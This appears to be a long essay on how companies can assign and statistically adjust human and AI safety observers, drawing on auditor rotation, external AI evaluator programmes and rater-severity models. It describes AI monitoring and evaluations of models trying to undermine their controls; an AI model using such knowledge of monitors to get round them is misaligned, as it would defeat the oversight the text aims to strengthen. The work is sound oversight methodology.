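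Evidence on mandatory rotation in finance is mixed. Italy required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that incoming firms needed more hours in their first year and that audited earnings were of lower quality in the early years after a change than later. In China, where individual partners have to rotate, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found a more favourable result in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* Auditors made companies correct their accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A partner who knows that someone else will soon look at the same books may be more careful.

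The two results are compatible, because a new partner can use their firm's existing knowledge of the client, which a new firm lacks. For AI auditing, this favours replacing people one at a time over replacing a whole team, at least where a setting is hard to learn.

Under all of these rules, the client still chooses its auditor. The rules also do little to make clients comparable. Comparing clients requires auditors who see several of them in the same year, which happens in finance because large firms serve many companies at once.

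### How AI companies choose their evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, they and four other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. That wording lets each company choose its own partner. The report describes open questions about who should fund the evaluators, how much access they will get and who they will report to.

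Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, for its closest form of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also names the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

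The evaluators' rights differ too. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access at Anthropic. METR, at the top level, can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from redactions in a few narrow categories. SecureBio, at the lowest, needs permission to publish. Anyone comparing their published reports would need to consider that Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable report by SecureBio, but not one by METR.

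OpenAI announced four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each has its own subject. Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These pilot lengths don't limit how often OpenAI can use the same evaluator again.

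OpenAI also decides much of what its evaluators see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest others. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. A safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complains that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

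Control over evidence matters for the same reason as control over assignment. If the clinic's managers choose which staff an auditor can interview and the coding tool's managers don't, the clinic may get a better report even if both auditors are equally strict.

METR is the only evaluator that both OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen, so in principle it could compare them. But its work at OpenAI focuses on the largest reinforcement-learning run and a test of monitoring, while its remit at Anthropic is broader. METR may also use different people at each company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the METR team at Anthropic may not share what it learns with its METR colleagues. METR's reports can't show that one company is safer than the other unless the same people ask the same questions at both.

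The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. It makes exceptions for models that are similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator but fail to find one. The company appoints the evaluators, but the AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This power is the closest existing counterpart to Gujarat's outside assigner.

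Two California bills from 2025 would regulate who can be in the pool. As introduced, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also collect complaints about them. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. A public register is a useful starting point for a random draw, but it doesn't determine how auditors are assigned.

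| Arrangement | Who selects the observer | Limit on tenure | Shared observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Three years in a row | Yes, up to 15 plants per team |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, by lot | The same rule, in a two-year trial | Yes |
| EU financial audit | Company | Usually ten years | Common |
| Digital Services Act | Platform | Ten years | Allowed |
| White House accord | Company | None in the quoted wording | Left to companies |
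| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | No limit announced | METR also works at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI | Pilots of fixed length | METR also works at Anthropic |
| EU code for AI models | Company | None | Allowed |
| EU AI Act, Commission's own evaluations | Commission | None | Possible |

These AI programmes mainly examine how companies train and test their models, and were not designed to compare deployment settings such as a clinic and a coding tool. A company could randomly assign observers to its deployment settings without changing any of these programmes, and it should also publish how it made the assignments. Staufer and colleagues scored evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information. The average score was lowest, at 0.15, for how auditors were selected and paid.

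### A workable protocol

The following steps combine the Gujarat reforms with the draw described earlier.

1. **Appoint an independent assigner.** For several companies, this could be a regulator or a jointly funded body. Within one company, it could be an internal audit department that reports to the board and not to the managers of the settings. The assigner pays the observers from a common fund, at a fixed rate that covers the work.
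2. **Clear the pool in advance.** Observers complete security checks, contracts and training before anyone knows where they will go. The managers of each setting agree to admit every observer who passes.
3. **Fix the exclusions.** Observers and managers declare conflicts before the draw, using a published list of valid reasons, such as owning shares in the client or having worked for it in the past two years. "She was unfair to us last time" is not on the list.
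4. **Draw the assignments and the replacements together.** If an observer falls ill, the next name on the random reserve list takes over, and nobody has to choose a substitute.
5. **Fix the end date.** A manager can't shorten an assignment because of a bad report or extend it because of a good one.
6. **Log every refusal, swap and withdrawal.** The log records who asked for the change, why, and whether they had already seen the setting or a draft report.
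7. **Check a random sample of the work**, without telling the observers which sessions.

The third step is the easiest to abuse. If managers can exclude observers without giving a reason, they regain a veto, this time before the assignment is made. The assigner can ask for evidence to support each exclusion and publish how many observers each setting's managers excluded. Readers should know if the clinic's managers have excluded five of seven observers and no other setting's managers have excluded more than one.

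A computer can work around ordinary conflicts by quickly repeating the draw until it avoids them all. Suppose each pairing of an observer with a setting has a 20 per cent chance of being forbidden. The seven-setting rotation uses 21 pairings, so on average about one draw in 108 would avoid every conflict. The assigner should first check that every setting has enough eligible observers.

### When observers refuse or swap

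Even with this protocol, some observers won't work where the draw assigns them. The analyst can then group the reports either by where each observer worked or by where she was assigned.

Suppose eight auditors draw lots, four for the clinic and four for the coding tool. Each group of four happens to contain two strict auditors with a severity of +1 and two lenient ones with a severity of −1. An average observer would score the clinic at 5.5 and the coding tool at 4.5, so the true gap is one point. After the draw, a lenient auditor who doesn't want the clinic swaps with a strict one who does. Leaving out interaction and noise, they report:

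| | Drawn for the clinic | Drawn for the coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Strict auditors | 6.5 and 6.5 | 5.5, and 6.5 after moving to the clinic |
| Lenient auditors | 4.5, and 3.5 after moving to the coding tool | 3.5 and 3.5 |
| **Average** | 5.25 | 4.75 |

When the auditors are grouped by where they worked, the clinic averages 6 and the coding tool 4. One swap doubled the gap to two points, because it left the clinic with three strict auditors and the coding tool with one.

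When the auditors are grouped by the setting they were drawn for, the averages are 5.25 and 4.75. This comparison is fair because the swap couldn't affect who was in which group. But the half-point gap is too small, because one auditor in each group worked in the other setting. Three quarters of those drawn for the clinic worked there, as did one quarter of those drawn for the coding tool, so the draw changed the share working in the clinic by one half. The analyst can correct for this by dividing 0.5 by one half, which gives the true gap of one point.

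Medical researchers call the first part of this calculation an intention-to-treat analysis, and economists call the whole calculation an instrumental-variable estimate. The estimate requires that the draw affect an auditor's report only by changing where she works. If auditors disagree about the gap, the result applies to those who went where the draw sent them, provided that nobody deliberately did the opposite. Dividing by one half also doubles the standard error, and if half of each group had swapped, the draw could not be used to learn anything about the settings. The log should therefore show how many observers moved as well as why.

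Swaps do less harm in a rotation because observers' severity still cancels, provided the analyst uses the settings each observer actually visited and the design stays connected. The exception is a swap that depends on an interaction between observer and setting, as when the former nurse swaps into the clinic. The company should report both analyses and, if the results differ by much, check which observers swapped.

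An observer who refuses an assignment and scores nothing leaves a gap in the data. Suppose the draw sends four auditors to the clinic, one refuses, and the other three give an average score of 6 on the 0 to 10 scale. With the missing score, the average could be anywhere from 4.5 to 7. A replacement can provide a fourth score, but it doesn't show what the auditor who refused would have reported. If that auditor agrees to score some stored sessions instead, the company can at least find out whether she is unusually strict.

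Refusals can distort a comparison between groups. In Gujarat, about 30 per cent of plants failed to submit an audit in a given year, so Duflo and colleagues measured emissions by surveying plants in both groups, whether or not they had submitted one. When they looked only at plants that had, the reduction in pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They suspect that some of the dirtiest plants under the old system had avoided reporting, which made that group look cleaner than it was.

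AI observers can refuse too. When a safeguard blocks an AI auditor in the clinic, the company should log this the same way and not quietly swap in a more compliant model.

### Confidentiality, security and the shortage of auditors

The strongest practical objection to moving auditors between companies is that they take one company's secrets to the next. Boero reports that Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. A leak could also help criminals. A company that fears leaks will probably give every outside auditor less access. If rotation meant that auditors saw only what was safe to show a competitor, their reports might be easier to compare but much less informative.

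Waiting periods reduce this risk but slow the rotation. OpenAI's protocol includes "cool-off periods." If an auditor spent four months at each company and had to wait six months in between, visiting three companies would take two years. The companies would probably have replaced their models several times by then, so the auditor's first and last reports would describe different generations of AI.

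The problem is smaller when one company moves auditors between its own settings, because they learn only one developer's secrets, though they may still see the records of patients or bank customers. The company can have them read transcripts on a secure computer, with names removed, and give each auditor only the sessions in their assigned cells. These limits are harder to apply to red-teamers, who need to use the live system or a copy of it.

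A shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. Few organisations can evaluate advanced AI models, and METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that the pool is small. Each exclusion shrinks it further. If only one qualified auditor remains for the clinic, a draw is pointless, and the company should admit that it chose her. With three or four, a draw is worthwhile, but managers can probably guess who is coming.

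Enlarging the pool takes money and time, and a steady supply of assigned work at a fair fee would help. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered in both years than the researchers needed, probably because the pay was good. AI auditing requires rarer skills, so firms may be slower to volunteer. In the meantime, a company can reserve its specialists for the sessions that need them and assign other observers by lot to everything else, including the settings that connect the design.

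## Analysing the reports

Once the observers have handed in their scores, the quickest analysis is to average them for each setting and rank the averages. In a rotation, those averages still contain the severities of whoever visited each setting. Removing them takes five steps:

1. Draw a table with a row for each observer and a column for each setting. Fill in the average score and the number of sessions in each cell.
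2. Check that the design is connected.
3. Estimate the setting effects and the observers' severities together.
4. Test for interaction, and look at the cells that fit worst.
5. Report the adjusted differences between settings, with their uncertainty, beside the raw ones.

### Adjusting the averages

Here is an invented set of results from the seven-setting rotation, with 20 sessions in each cell:

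| Observer | Clinic | Customer support | Coding tool | Tutoring | Bank | Recruitment | Legal help line | Observer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 4.6 | – | 4.2 | – | – | – | 5.8 |
| 2 | – | 3.6 | 4.8 | – | 4.8 | – | – | 4.4 |
| 3 | – | – | 5.6 | 4.3 | – | 6.3 | – | 5.4 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 3.4 | 4.4 | – | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5.9 | – | – | – | 5.3 | 5.0 | – | 5.4 |
| 6 | – | 5.2 | – | – | – | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
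| 7 | 4.8 | – | 3.6 | – | – | – | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| **Raw average** | 6.43 | 4.47 | 4.67 | 3.97 | 4.83 | 5.90 | 4.73 | 5.0 |
| **Adjusted level** | 6.67 | 3.84 | 5.00 | 3.63 | 5.34 | 5.43 | 5.09 | 5.0 |

To check that the design is connected, the company can mark one observer and every setting she scored, then everyone else who scored those settings, then their other settings, and so on until there is nothing new to mark. If any settings are still unmarked, the design is disconnected. The company should run this check on the final table, because a refusal or a resignation may have broken a link that was in the plan. Some statistical software drops a term without warning when the design is disconnected and prints estimates anyway.

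In a balanced rotation, the adjustment can be done on a pocket calculator. The recruitment office has a raw average of 5.90, but its three observers (3, 5 and 6) averaged 5.57 across everything they scored, so they seem to be a strict group. The office's average is 0.33 points above theirs. This difference is slightly too small because the observers' averages include their scores for recruitment. Multiplying it by 9/7, the inverse of the design's efficiency, corrects for this and gives 0.43, so the adjusted level is 5.43. The same steps give the bank an adjusted level of 5.34. In an unbalanced design, a regression with one term for each setting and one for each observer makes the same adjustment.

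The results that matter are the differences between settings:

| Comparison | Raw difference | Adjusted difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic minus bank | 1.60 | 1.33 | 0.13 to 2.53 |
| Recruitment minus bank | 1.07 | 0.09 | −1.11 to 1.29 |
| Bank minus customer support | 0.37 | 1.50 | 0.30 to 2.70 |

Most of the apparent gap between recruitment and the bank came from differences between observers, while the gap between the bank and customer support was larger than it looked. Printing the raw differences beside the adjusted ones lets readers see how much each conclusion depends on the adjustment and look up which observers caused the change.

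These intervals suit a company that chose its comparisons in advance. If it searches all 21 pairs for the largest gaps, it needs wider intervals, of about two points in either direction. With the wider intervals, only the differences between the clinic and customer support and between the clinic and tutoring are clearly above zero. The intervals also assume that errors are roughly bell-shaped. A company that assigned its observers at random can avoid this assumption by using a randomization test.

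### Testing for interaction

The fitted model gives every cell an expected score, which is the setting's adjusted level plus the observer's severity. As in a G study, the residuals, or differences between actual and expected scores, consist of interaction and noise. Examining them extends the loop check from three settings to the whole table. The residuals have a variance of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for noise. Without any interaction, a ratio that large would occur about one time in eight.

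That doesn't mean the company can assume there is no interaction. The variances in the running example include an interaction, but this test would detect it only about 37 per cent of the time in the rotation and about 80 per cent with full crossing. It is safer to base the intervals on the full 0.32, as the table above does, whether or not the test is significant.

The analyst should then look at individual cells. The worst fit is observer 1 in the clinic, who reported 8.6 against a fitted value of 7.76. This gap understates how unusual her score is, because the score itself pulled the fitted value up. When the model is fitted to only the other 20 cells, it predicts 6.39, so she is 2.2 points above what her scores elsewhere and her colleagues' scores in the clinic suggest. Leaving out this cell reduces the gap between the clinic and the bank from 1.33 to 0.70 points. It also reduces observer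 1's estimated severity from 1.09 to 0.45, because much of her apparent strictness came from the clinic.

The company shouldn't delete the cell for that reason. Observer 1 may be the only person who understood what went wrong in the clinic. But anyone who reports the 1.33 should also say that nearly half of it depends on one person's 20 sessions.

### Fixed observers or a sample?

In statistical software, the analyst usually has to specify whether to treat observers as fixed or random. "Random" here means the analyst regards them as a sample from a larger pool, whether or not the company assigned them by lot. The choice affects severity and interaction differently, so it helps to make it separately for each.

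If observers' severities are treated as fixed effects, the analysis compares settings only within each observer's scores. If they are treated as random effects, it also draws some evidence from the differences between observers' averages, since an observer who visited three risky settings should have a higher average than one who visited three safe ones. This evidence is valid only if observers did not choose their settings, so random effects suit a company that assigned its observers by lot.

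In the seven-setting rotation, it makes little difference whether the analysis treats observers' severities as fixed or random. Treating them as random would put only about 4 per cent of the weight on comparisons between observers and reduce the standard error of a difference from 0.56 to 0.54 points. A company that has any doubt about its assignments can therefore treat severities as fixed and lose little precision. When each observer sees only one setting, the analysis has to treat severities as random and rely on random assignment, because fixed severities would leave nothing to compare.

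The analysis should usually treat the interaction as random. If it is treated as fixed, only session noise counts as error, and the standard error in the example falls from 0.52 to 0.41 points. As with full crossing, the smaller figure is appropriate only if the company will keep using the same observers. An analyst can also get the smaller figure accidentally by entering all 420 sessions as if they were independent. Adding a random term for each cell prevents this mistake.

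Random effects treat the observers as a sample from a wider population, and Mignemi and Manolopoulou point out that a very small group of raters may not represent that population. They also question the usual assumption that rater effects follow a bell curve, because real data sometimes show clusters. If clinicians are strict and programmers lenient, for example, a model with a single bell curve would pull both groups' estimates towards the middle, where there are few observers. Mignemi and Manolopoulou's model allows for clusters without fixing the number in advance. With seven observers, including a term for profession is simpler.

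### Ordered scores and the many-facet Rasch model

The analysis so far treats severity as a number of points, which stops working near the ends of the scale. It also assumes that every step is the same size, although observers may need to see much more to go from 7 to 8 than from 1 to 2. Educational testing has a standard model for ordered scores, the many-facet Rasch model. The "facets" are whatever affects a score, such as the setting and the observer.

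The model describes how likely an observer is to choose one score over the score just below it. With higher scores meaning more problems, it can be written as

log (probability of score k ÷ probability of score k − 1) = setting level + severity − threshold for k

The left side is the log-odds, measured in logits. The threshold shows how hard it is to reach score k from the score below. An observer whose severity is 1 logit higher has 2.7 times the odds of choosing the higher of any two neighbouring scores.

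Take a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1. These are the average scores that the model predicts:

| Setting level | Average observer | Observer with severity +1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.22 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.87 | 0.20 |

The strict observer is equally strict in both settings, but in the riskier one her colleague's scores are already near the top of the scale, so hers can't be much higher. Someone analysing the scores in points would conclude that she becomes more lenient in the risky setting and would report an interaction, which isn't needed in the Rasch model. When scores pile up at one end of the scale, this model is worth fitting before looking for reasons why an observer changed her standards. When cell averages are in the middle of the scale, the two methods will probably give similar results.

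The thresholds can also show problems with the answer scale. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine AI models answered ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated thresholds were out of order, which means neighbouring answers did not work as successive steps. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence question, so a check of agreement alone would have missed the problem. The usual remedy is to merge answers. A company whose observers rarely use some of the eleven scores from 0 to 10 could do the same.

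Some versions of the model also give each observer her own thresholds. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses one to identify raters who avoid both ends of the scale. These raters make good and bad material look more alike, and a constant correction can't fix that. For AI judges, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to estimate severity and three other biases, including a preference for longer answers. According to the paper, fitting such a model takes negligible computing compared with running the judges.

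Published severities can have opposite signs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish study ratings of quality, where a harsh rater gives low marks, so their formula subtracts severity. Sachdeva and Boudol subtract it too, but their high scores mean more hateful content. A rater with high severity in their paper therefore flags fewer comments and would count as lenient in the model used for the seven settings. Comparing severities from two papers requires knowing whether a high score is good or bad and whether the formula adds or subtracts severity.

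### How much raters differed in 2026

The largest of the 2026 measurements comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, in which every judge scored every essay. On the 977 Brazilian essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient of 12 AI judges averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. That 219-point spread is about 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation between judges was 64 points, or 0.64 on the 0-to-10 scale, not far from the 0.8 in the running example.

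The judges' correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation doesn't change if a judge takes 100 points off every essay, so a company that chooses its monitors by their correlation with human marks learns nothing about how strict they are.

Trained human raters can be much closer together. On four sets of American essays, the average marks of two trained raters differed by 1 per cent of the scale or less, while the AI judges were spread over 15 to 33 per cent. But large testing organisations train and calibrate their raters for years, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note, while many people who rate AI outputs come from small, temporary pools. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues also had a calibrated rubric but disagreed widely about AI responses, so the task probably matters as well as the training.

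*LLM Judges as Raters* also measured how far a judge's severity carries over from one task to another. Across eight essay topics marked with the same guide, the interaction between judge and topic accounted for only 1.0 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 16.7 per cent for severity, which is encouraging for rotation. Across the American essay sets, however, which had different guides and scales, a judge's severity could vary widely. Qwen3-32B was stricter than the human raters by 1.1 per cent of the scale on one set and by 31.6 per cent on another. Rewording the guide also changed the judges' order of strictness, slightly in Portuguese and considerably in English. Essay topics are more alike than a clinic and a coding tool, so the interaction would probably exceed 1.0 per cent across deployment settings. Still, the results support using one scoring guide in every setting.

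Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine AI models flagged hateful content more readily than the median human did, and that their standards depended on which group a comment targeted. They estimated an interaction between each model and each of 14 targeted groups. Of these 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about a dozen at most. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity would predict. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly more reluctant to flag, and in the most affected one the odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by nearly half.

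Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish looked at whether adjusting for rater severity changes a ranking. They reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models trained in different ways. In the raw averages, the best AI model was T5. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. They conclude that lenient raters had made some sources look strong and harsh raters had made others look weak.

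The data do not fully support this conclusion. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater's constant severity should already have mostly cancelled out of the raw comparison. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, because they could not estimate a version with all the sources together. Each fit has its own zero point, so comparing sources across fits requires a further assumption, such as that the raters were on average equally strict about all of them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and a company that wants to compare settings has to include them in the same model instead of fitting each one separately.

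### A strict reviewer who hid an improvement

Zhang and Esposito provide a clearer case, with an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. They used a checklist with nine families of items, such as latency and audio quality. The main score is the average of the nine, in standard deviations, and higher is better here. The contexts in this study are periods of time, so Zhang and Esposito tested whether the agent improved from one batch to the next rather than whether it works better in one deployment setting than in another.

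Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and took roughly half of each batch. In the batches they shared, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

From 9 May to 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13. In the 10 August batch, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43 per cent. Because he scores 0.79 lower than A, this reduced the batch average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34, compared with May, when A worked alone. Adding that back shows that the agent improved by about 0.48 (the published figures are rounded), most of which did not appear in the raw average.

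The monthly trends show the same thing:

| Analysis | Change per month, in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Adjusted for reviewers | 0.102 | 0.021 |
| Reviewer A's scores only | 0.124 | 0.023 |

The last row is a useful check because it needs no estimate of B's severity, but it was possible only because A stayed. In a shared batch, both reviewers score the same agent, so the gap between their scores shows the difference in severity. A's scores in two batches show how the agent changed. If B had replaced A on 21 May, the design would have been disconnected, and a new reviewer's strictness would have looked like a decline in the agent's behaviour.

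#### Why one correction per reviewer is not enough

The gap of 0.79 is an average of very different gaps. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. Adding 0.79 to all his scores would still leave his latency scores too low and would make his conversation structure scores much too high. A firm that fixes whichever family has the lowest score could then fix the wrong one.

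The reviewers differed most on items that require a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and differed little on whether the video froze. B flagged critical failures, such as lost data, in 2.0 per cent of recordings, compared with 5.0 per cent for A, so he wasn't stricter about everything. A company with a similar checklist should estimate each reviewer's severity separately for each type of failure, and combine the types only after adjusting for it.

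#### What the rejected test implies

Zhang and Esposito also tested whether the gap between A and B stayed the same over time. In the nine batches that A and B shared, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, more variation than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.015). So the assumption of constant severity is false, and the data contain an interaction between reviewer and period.

How much this distorts the results depends on the size of the interaction. A rough calculation from the nine published gaps suggests that the true gap varied with a standard deviation of about 0.11. In a batch where B scored 43 per cent of the recordings, a deviation that large would shift the adjusted average by about 0.05. That is small compared with the improvement of roughly half a standard deviation over the whole period, but it could matter when comparing two neighbouring batches. Zhang and Esposito make a similar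 distinction, trusting the adjustment to show movement over months but not the level of any single batch. With enough data, nearly any test of constant severity will reject it, so a company should ask how far the variation could shift its result.

The study is a preliminary working paper, and several of its assumptions are hard to check. The adjustment is correct only if the recordings in each batch were divided between the reviewers at random, or at least so that both got equally difficult ones. If B received the harder interviews, part of the 0.79 reflects difficulty rather than severity. If both reviewers became more lenient over the summer, the trend would include that change too, and using A's scores alone wouldn't remove it. The applicants also changed, with software jobs rising from 17 per cent of interviews in March to 27 per cent in May. The study also doesn't show that B would have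 been equally strict about a different AI system in a different setting.

### What a large interaction can mean

Suppose that the interaction is large, as it was for observer 1 in the clinic. She may have expertise that her colleagues lack, she may apply a different standard there, or the assistant may have behaved differently with her. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, but her sessions can. The company should give her 20 clinic sessions to a second observer and to a medical specialist, neither of whom knows her scores:

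| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist confirms failures that the second observer missed | Expertise | Use qualified observers in the clinic and treat the other clinic scores as too low |
| Everyone describes the same events, but only observer 1 counts them as failures | A different standard | Settle the rule in the scoring guide and score the sessions again |
| The second observer also scores these sessions high, but not other people's clinic sessions | Different sessions or a reaction to the observer | Compare the questions asked and what the assistant could tell about the observer |

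The last result is the most likely for a red-teamer. For a monitor who only reads logs, it would suggest she received unusually bad sessions.

One odd cell can also be part of a pattern. If every observer with medical training scores the clinic higher than expected, the company should add a term for that group to the model. The model then estimates two gaps between the clinic and the other settings, one from the scores of medically trained observers and one from everyone else's.

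Human and AI observers may differ in a similar way. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model separately to eight people's and 17 AI judges' ratings of 1,600 summaries. They then looked for ratings that were still far from the model's predictions after it had allowed for severity. The two groups agreed to some extent on which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37), but hardly at all on which ratings were hard to predict (0.15). AI judges' ratings differed greatly from the predictions on whether a summary was faithful to its source, while people's ratings did so on whether it was coherent.

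These were small AI models that run on ordinary hardware, and large unexplained variation can come from disagreement or from a poorly fitting statistical model. But the result is a reason to inspect human and AI monitors separately. If a company pools them and finds a moderate interaction overall, the AI monitors may be consistent in one setting and erratic in another, while the human monitors show the opposite pattern.

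When a large interaction remains unexplained, a single ranking still makes sense if all the observers find the clinic worse than the bank and disagree only about how much worse. If some find the bank worse, the report should instead show the difference each observer found between the two.

### Empty cells

An empty cell does little harm to the analysis if the company planned it before anyone scored a session. More than half the cells in the seven-setting rotation are empty by design, and a random draw decided which ones. Empty cells can distort the results when the reason they are empty is related to what the score would have been.

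Even a sensible rule can distort the averages. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems for emotional companionship, used three AI judges, and some of its comparisons exclude a judge that comes from the same developer as the system under test. The benchmark estimated how lenient each judge was in English, in points, where a higher score is better:

| Judge | Leniency |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.477 |
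| GPT-5.1 | −0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.469 |

When Claude Opus 4.8 was the system under test, the excluded judge was the strictest, and the other two were lenient by 0.23 points on average. For GPT-5.5, the excluded judge was the neutral one, and the leniency and strictness of the other two almost cancelled out. The exclusion rule alone therefore gave Claude an advantage of 0.23 points, and the simple average put it first. Correcting for severity moved it to third place, and the fuller model used for the benchmark's final ranking put it second. In Chinese, where the judges differed by 0.61 points instead of 0.95, the simple average did not put the wrong system first.

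The correction works here because we know the reason for the empty cells, which is the developer's name. Refusals are harder to correct for. A safeguard may block an AI auditor in the riskiest setting, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol in the audits by Slater and colleagues, or a human auditor may decline to work there. The fitted model fills the gap by adding the observer's usual severity to the setting's level. If observer 1 had refused to enter the clinic, the model would have predicted 6.39 for her, and nobody would have known that she would have reported 8.6. The adjustment assumes that a missing observer would have behaved as she did elsewhere, and her refusal is a reason to doubt that.

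Refusals can also affect part of a cell. Suppose an AI monitor gets 20 stored clinic transcripts, and a safeguard blocks eight of them because they describe overdoses. The monitor gives the other 12 an average score of 3, which makes the clinic look fairly safe. A human monitor has scored all 20, with an average of 3.5 on the same 12 and 7 on the blocked eight. The AI monitor was half a point more lenient on the transcripts that both scored. If it had been equally lenient on the blocked eight, it would have given them an average of 6.5, and its average for the clinic would have been 4.4. This correction is possible only because both monitors were given the same transcripts. It can't be made when a red-teamer refuses to attack the clinic's assistant, because there are no sessions for anyone else to score.

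The company should therefore publish the number of completed, refused and blocked sessions for every cell. It shouldn't record a refusal as a score of 0, since that would count the most alarming material as free of problems. It can also repeat the analysis with a range of plausible values for each missing score. If the clinic is still the worst setting across that range, the refusals don't affect that conclusion.

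### Relative levels

Adjustment puts the settings on a common scale, but somebody has to choose the scale's zero point. In the seven-setting example, setting the average observer's severity to zero puts the clinic at 6.67. The clinic would be at 7.76 by observer 1's standards and 5.29 by observer 7's. It is 1.33 points worse than the bank in all three cases, as long as severity is constant.

This is enough to decide which setting to fix first, but whether the clinic exceeds a fixed limit of 6 depends on whose standard applies. A company that needs such a limit has to choose the standard openly and explain the choice.

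The adjustment also doesn't show which observer is correct. Zhang and Esposito express their results on reviewer A's scale because she was there throughout, and they say they can't tell whether A or B was right about the agent. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured severity against human marks, then repeated the calculation with the average AI judge as the zero point. The order of the judges and the 219-point spread stayed the same, but a judge could change from strict to lenient or the reverse. A severity estimate measures how far an observer is from a reference. If the reference is a panel of AI judges that all overlook the same dangerous advice, the one observer who notices it will have the highest severity.

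## What to do when observers cannot be moved

All of these adjustments need observers who have scored sessions in more than one setting, and sometimes no observer can do that. The company can still move transcripts between settings, give every observer the same sessions to score, or look for one person whom every setting will admit. If none of that is possible, it can try a statistical correction, or at least work out how wrong its comparison could be. The later options are generally weaker because they rely less on evidence and more on assumptions.

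### Exchanging transcripts

Suppose that monitor A works only on the coding tool and reports an average of 6, while monitor B works only on customer support and reports 4. These are the two reports that earlier fitted opposite truths. A third person draws 20 of each monitor's sessions at random, removes the scores and the monitor's name, and sends them to the other monitor. The results are:

| | Scored by A | Scored by B |
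|---|---|---|
| Coding tool transcripts | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Customer support transcripts | 5.2 | 4.0 |

A scores the coding transcripts 0.8 points higher than B does and the support transcripts 1.2 points higher, so A is about one point stricter. A rates the coding tool 0.8 points worse than customer support and B rates it 1.2 points worse, for an average of one point, which is half of the reported difference.

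For monitors, exchanging transcripts is full crossing on a small scale. With the variances from the running example, it cuts the standard error of the difference from 1.41 points to 0.71. That is still too large to be confident about a one-point difference, but the exchange takes only 40 extra scores, or 20 hours of work. Exchanging just five transcripts in each direction gives a standard error of 0.81. With seven monitors, the transcripts can follow the seven-setting rotation while the monitors stay where they are.

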